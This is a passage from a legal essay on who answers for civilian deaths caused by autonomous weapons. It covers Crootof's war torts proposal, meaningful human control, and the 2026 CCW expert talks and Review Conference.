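If the alternatives are insufficient, Chengeta cannot regard State responsibility as a substitute for convicting individuals. His position implies that the forms of responsibility complement each other, as Pacholska and the SIPRI study say of State and individual responsibility. But that does not mean there is a gap whenever one form is missing. Few lawyers would call it a defect in the law that soldiers go unpunished for honest mistakes. A victim's right to a remedy requires only that at least one body have a duty to investigate and pay. The State is currently the best candidate, but it may have both a defence on breach and immunity from suit.

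### Paying without a crime

In her 2016 article *War Torts*, Crootof proposed making States pay for serious violations of IHL by autonomous weapons even when nobody is criminally at fault. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. Crootof compares AWS to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which injured many people by accident and encouraged the growth of modern tort law. Her scheme would supplement criminal law, so courts could still convict an operator who killed deliberately.

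The proposal separates compensation from guilt, which is what the families need, but it requires a violation of IHL. If an honest mistake does not violate the rule of distinction, the unforeseeable error is not a war tort in this sense. Crootof removed that limit in a second article, *War Torts* (2022), which proposes that States pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war. The families would then only have to show that the State's attack killed their relatives.

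International law already has a similar rule for spacecraft. A State that launches a satellite must pay for damage the satellite causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. Pacholska notes that no general regime of this kind exists for objects belonging to States.

Under existing law an unforeseeable error may cost the State nothing, whereas an army that has to pay for every error has a reason to buy more reliable weapons. That is an argument for payment even if it risks turning civilian deaths into an ordinary cost of war. The political objection is more serious, because the States most likely to use AWS would have to agree to pay and either waive immunity or accept a tribunal that could hear the claims.

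### Dividing responsibility

In 2013, Heyns suggested several solutions, including splitting responsibility for the attack among those who made, programmed, ordered and used the weapon. This idea responds to the problem of many hands, but Chengeta rejected it in his thesis, *The challenges of increased autonomy in weapon systems*.

The rejection is sound for criminal guilt. Each defendant must have had the required mens rea, and a court cannot combine the innocent states of mind of a programmer, a commander and an operator into one guilty mind. If several people commit a crime together, each is guilty of the whole crime, though their sentences may differ.

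Courts often divide compensation after accidents with several causes. Suppose a tribunal awards the families $12 million and assigns 50 per cent of the responsibility to the State, 40 per cent to the manufacturer and 10 per cent to the sensor supplier. If each pays only its own share and the State successfully claims immunity, the families lose $6 million. If each is liable for the full amount, the families can collect all $12 million from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover the others' shares. The second arrangement protects victims much better, although companies would charge more for weapons that exposed them to the State's share.

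Bo and colleagues describe State responsibility as collective, because it covers the many officials through whom a State carries out its obligations. Under existing rules, the families would not have to prove whether a reviewer, a trainer or a commander had failed, as long as they could show that the State had breached an obligation. State responsibility would not cover a private manufacturer, so a rule for sharing compensation would be most useful there.

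But a rule for dividing responsibility applies only if someone is already responsible. If the manufacturer has a defence and the State has broken no rule, there is no responsibility to divide after the unforeseeable error. Sharing compensation would help those families only if States first accepted a duty to pay without fault, as Crootof's wider scheme would require.

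## Human control as the remedy, and the talks at the United Nations

A duty to compensate the families regardless of fault would help them after the attack on the bus, while a requirement of meaningful human control would apply before the attack and affect whether anyone could be guilty of it. If an operator sees the bus, recognises the passengers as civilians and lets the weapon fire, the operator has the intent and knowledge that criminal law requires.

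Governments use several names for this control. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", and others speak of "sufficient human control". In *Autonomous Armed Drones and the Challenges to Multilateral Consensus on Value-Based Regulation*, a book chapter on the UN talks, Chengeta considers the substance of the control and the standards it has to meet important, but not the name.

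The tests of criminal liability suggest that, for control to have that substance, the operator would need to understand how the weapon can go wrong and have enough information and time to tell a bus from a troop carrier before it fires. There would also have to be a working way to stop the attack. An operator who chooses only the town and the type of target at launch has a form of control, but does not know what the weapon will hit an hour later.

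Even with close human control, there would not always be someone to convict, because an operator who studies the camera image carefully may still mistake a bus for a troop carrier. Human control would therefore reduce the gap in criminal law to roughly what it already is for human soldiers.

Human control could also weaken the families' claim against the State. On Pacholska's reasoning about the gun at the military base, if an operator wrongly confirms the target, that confirmation may protect the State without making the operator guilty. Human control therefore seems more useful for preventing deaths than for helping families obtain redress.

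### How much follows from the definition

Chengeta defines "AWS" narrowly, as only those weapons without meaningful human control, so the term already contains much of his conclusion. Under this definition, a rule requiring such control is also a ban on AWS.

On 4 September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (the GGE on LAWS), which conducts the CCW talks, agreed on a description of these weapons for the first time, and it differs from Chengeta's. It covers weapons and technology that together can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", as the legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A system therefore fits the description because of what it can do, whatever the degree of human control. The experts also called for human judgement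 and control over these weapons, so they assumed that an AWS can be under human control. If they are right, Chengeta's conclusion does not follow from the definition alone but also depends on how an army uses the weapon.

The description excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and the timing, according to the Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). In a meeting for which the United Nations has published an automatic transcript, the group's chair explained that picking out a particular enemy formation counts as choosing a specific group of targets, but naming only a class of targets and leaving the system to decide which members to attack does not. An operator who sends a weapon over a town to look for troop carriers is therefore using an AWS, while one who picks out a single column of vehicles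 and the moment to strike it is not. This distinction is also sensible for criminal law, because only the second operator knows which vehicles the weapon is meant to hit.

Sari thinks the description leaves important questions open. Its reference to components "operating together" could cover a loose network in which one sensor finds the target, another system validates it and a third fires, with the roles changing from attack to attack. It may then be impossible to say in advance which equipment makes up the weapon. That would worsen the problem of many hands, since investigators would have to work out which equipment had formed the weapon before they could ask who had controlled it.

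### Approving the machine's choice

Suppose the weapon had labelled the bus a troop carrier and the operator had pressed "yes" when prompted to confirm. There would then be a human act and a clear causal link to the deaths, both of which are in doubt in autonomous attacks. But this would do little to establish mens rea, because the operator believed the label, and a court that requires intent and knowledge would acquit.

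An approval of this kind mainly records who gave it. It may even be worse than no approval if it leads commanders to blame whoever was nearest, as Bo warns. People also tend to trust machines too much, which is known as automation bias.

An operator's approval is a stronger basis for accountability if the operator sees the evidence and not just the label. Someone who sees a clear picture of passengers boarding a bus and still confirms the strike either knows that they are civilians or consciously takes the risk. The accountability gap narrows mainly because the operator can see the evidence and has time to consider it, and only slightly because the operator presses a button.

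Armies can also control a weapon by restricting what it may attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, proposed in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that AWS attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that soldiers use for a while but that is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The limit would prevent that error, but it would not have saved the twelve people in the invented case, where the software misidentified the bus as a military vehicle.

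The experts' agreement does not settle how much control is enough. Turkey joined it on the understanding that the references to control create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant, direct control. At a preparatory meeting that same month, Russia said that States should decide on the forms and methods of control themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. A State could read the agreement as requiring a person to approve every strike, or only a careful decision at launch.

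### Who is likely to be harmed

In *Autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in *Reclaiming human rights in a changing world order*, Chengeta (2022) connects the accountability gap with racial oppression. Software trained mainly on images of one population may recognise other people less reliably. If those people also live under governments and courts that have long rejected their complaints, a defence such as "nobody could have foreseen it" removes one of their few remedies.

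Racial bias is hard to treat as an unforeseeable error, however, because testers can measure whether a system misidentifies one group more often than another. Commanders who deploy a system after such tests are taking a known risk. If nobody tested for bias, the State may have failed in its duty to review the weapon. Bias therefore makes an accountability gap more unjust, but it also makes it easier to find somebody at fault.

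In 2019, Chengeta saw a draft CCW report lose a paragraph warning that AWS could worsen racial and gender discrimination. He writes that no State contested the paragraph in the meeting, but it was missing from the version delegates received that evening. South Africa and Canada asked why, without result. The 2026 report mentions bias again, but as a technical matter, and calls for measures against it in data and AI models.

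The CCW is also limited because it applies only to armed conflict. The ICRC warns that weapons designed to attack people may end up being used in policing, where human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A CCW protocol on their use in war would not protect demonstrators from a police force that had acquired them. A ban on developing them, which the ICRC also wants, would give demonstrators some indirect protection.

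### Accountability in the experts' texts

Accountability has been on the CCW's agenda throughout its talks on autonomous weapons. The expert meeting of April 2016 recommended setting up a formal group, the GGE, and included legal and political responsibility among the subjects for it to consider. In 2019, the GGE adopted eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

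According to Chengeta, most States also wanted a guiding principle on meaningful human control, but the United States resisted, and the report referred to "human–machine interaction" instead. He thinks a fair compromise would have included both sides' terms, since nobody had asked to exclude the American one. The States ended up with a principle that people remain accountable, but none requiring the control that would make it possible to hold them accountable.

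The principle rules out the excuse that the weapon, not the accused, made the decision. But it does not identify who is accountable if every human involved acted properly.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a more detailed draft from December of that year, would keep States and individuals responsible "for their decisions with regard to LAWS", in accordance with applicable international law. This wording preserves existing liability without adding any. In the unforeseeable version of the attack, the operator would be responsible for a lawful decision to release the weapon.

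The draft would also have required States to have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that might involve violations of IHL. This would have given the families part of what they are owed under the right to a remedy, but the armed forces could have been left to investigate themselves, and the section on accountability did not provide for compensation.

The same section recommended clear interfaces, instructions and training, partly to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements". The phrase is awkward for accountability because it covers both unforeseeable errors and known risks. An operator who expects mistakes still does not intend any particular one, so the phrase can make a culpable decision look like an accident. It also draws attention to a shared failure of design and training, for which no individual has to answer.

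In September 2026 the experts adopted a report that superseded this draft. The report restates that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, and calls for a responsible human chain of command, limits on targets, area and duration, and the means to deactivate the weapon where feasible. But France listed the practical implementation of accountability among the subjects missing from the report, and Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

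The ICRC regretted the absence of bans on AWS that target people and on AWS whose behaviour is unpredictable. A ban on unpredictable AWS would matter more for accountability. If using such a weapon were itself a violation, victims of a known risk would not have to prove that anyone had intended to hit them. Victims of an unforeseeable error would gain less, because the weapon would have seemed predictable in every test.

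### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts left the next step to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. Support for a treaty had grown. In September 2025, 42 States had called the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

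The CCW decides by consensus, however, and the proposals before the conference were far apart. 日本時事新聞 compares them with the final document:

| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
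| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. Russia also saw no convincing case for new prohibitions. Austria and its partners replied that States should settle the remaining disagreements through negotiations rather than another round of discussion.

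The final document tasks the experts with producing, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how IHL applies to these weapons and how States should implement it. They must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing, and recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The document does not use the word "negotiate", but the decision goes further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for the "elements" of an instrument.

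The final document does not name the States that objected. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the fullest account of the closed meetings, though part of it is hearsay. At about two o'clock on the last morning, the draft was still a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped "prohibitions and restrictions".

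Løvold regards the result as a victory for Russia and the United States, since either can veto binding rules in 2028. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Both descriptions can be true, because the experts will now draft an instrument, but any one State can stop it from becoming law.

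### Whether to leave the CCW

Chengeta had criticised the CCW on these grounds years earlier. He accepted that the United States and Russia were free to stay out of a treaty, but questioned why they should be able to stop other States from negotiating one. In his view, powerful States prefer the CCW to bodies that vote because consensus protects their privileges.

Their veto applies only within the CCW, though. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did so in separate treaties, in 1997 and 2008. The usual objection to doing the same for AWS is that the treaty would mainly bind countries that do not have the weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, asked in 2020 whether such a treaty could be considered effective. South Africa, which supports binding rules, also warned in September 2026 against moving the talks elsewhere.

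Chengeta answers that a treaty can create a norm that puts pressure on States outside it and may in time become customary law. He gives the example of the Obama administration, which restricted its use of anti-personnel mines although the United States had not joined the ban. But he also reports that President Trump cancelled that policy in 2020, so the pressure did not last. Customary law might not bind the United States or Russia either, because a State that persistently objects while a rule is forming is not bound by it, and both are already objecting.

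A separate treaty could still help victims. It could cover policing as well as war, and its members could agree to compensate people harmed by their weapons and to open their courts to claims against manufacturers on their territory. The families of the people on the bus would benefit if the State that released the weapon had joined the treaty, or if a company in a member State had built the weapon.
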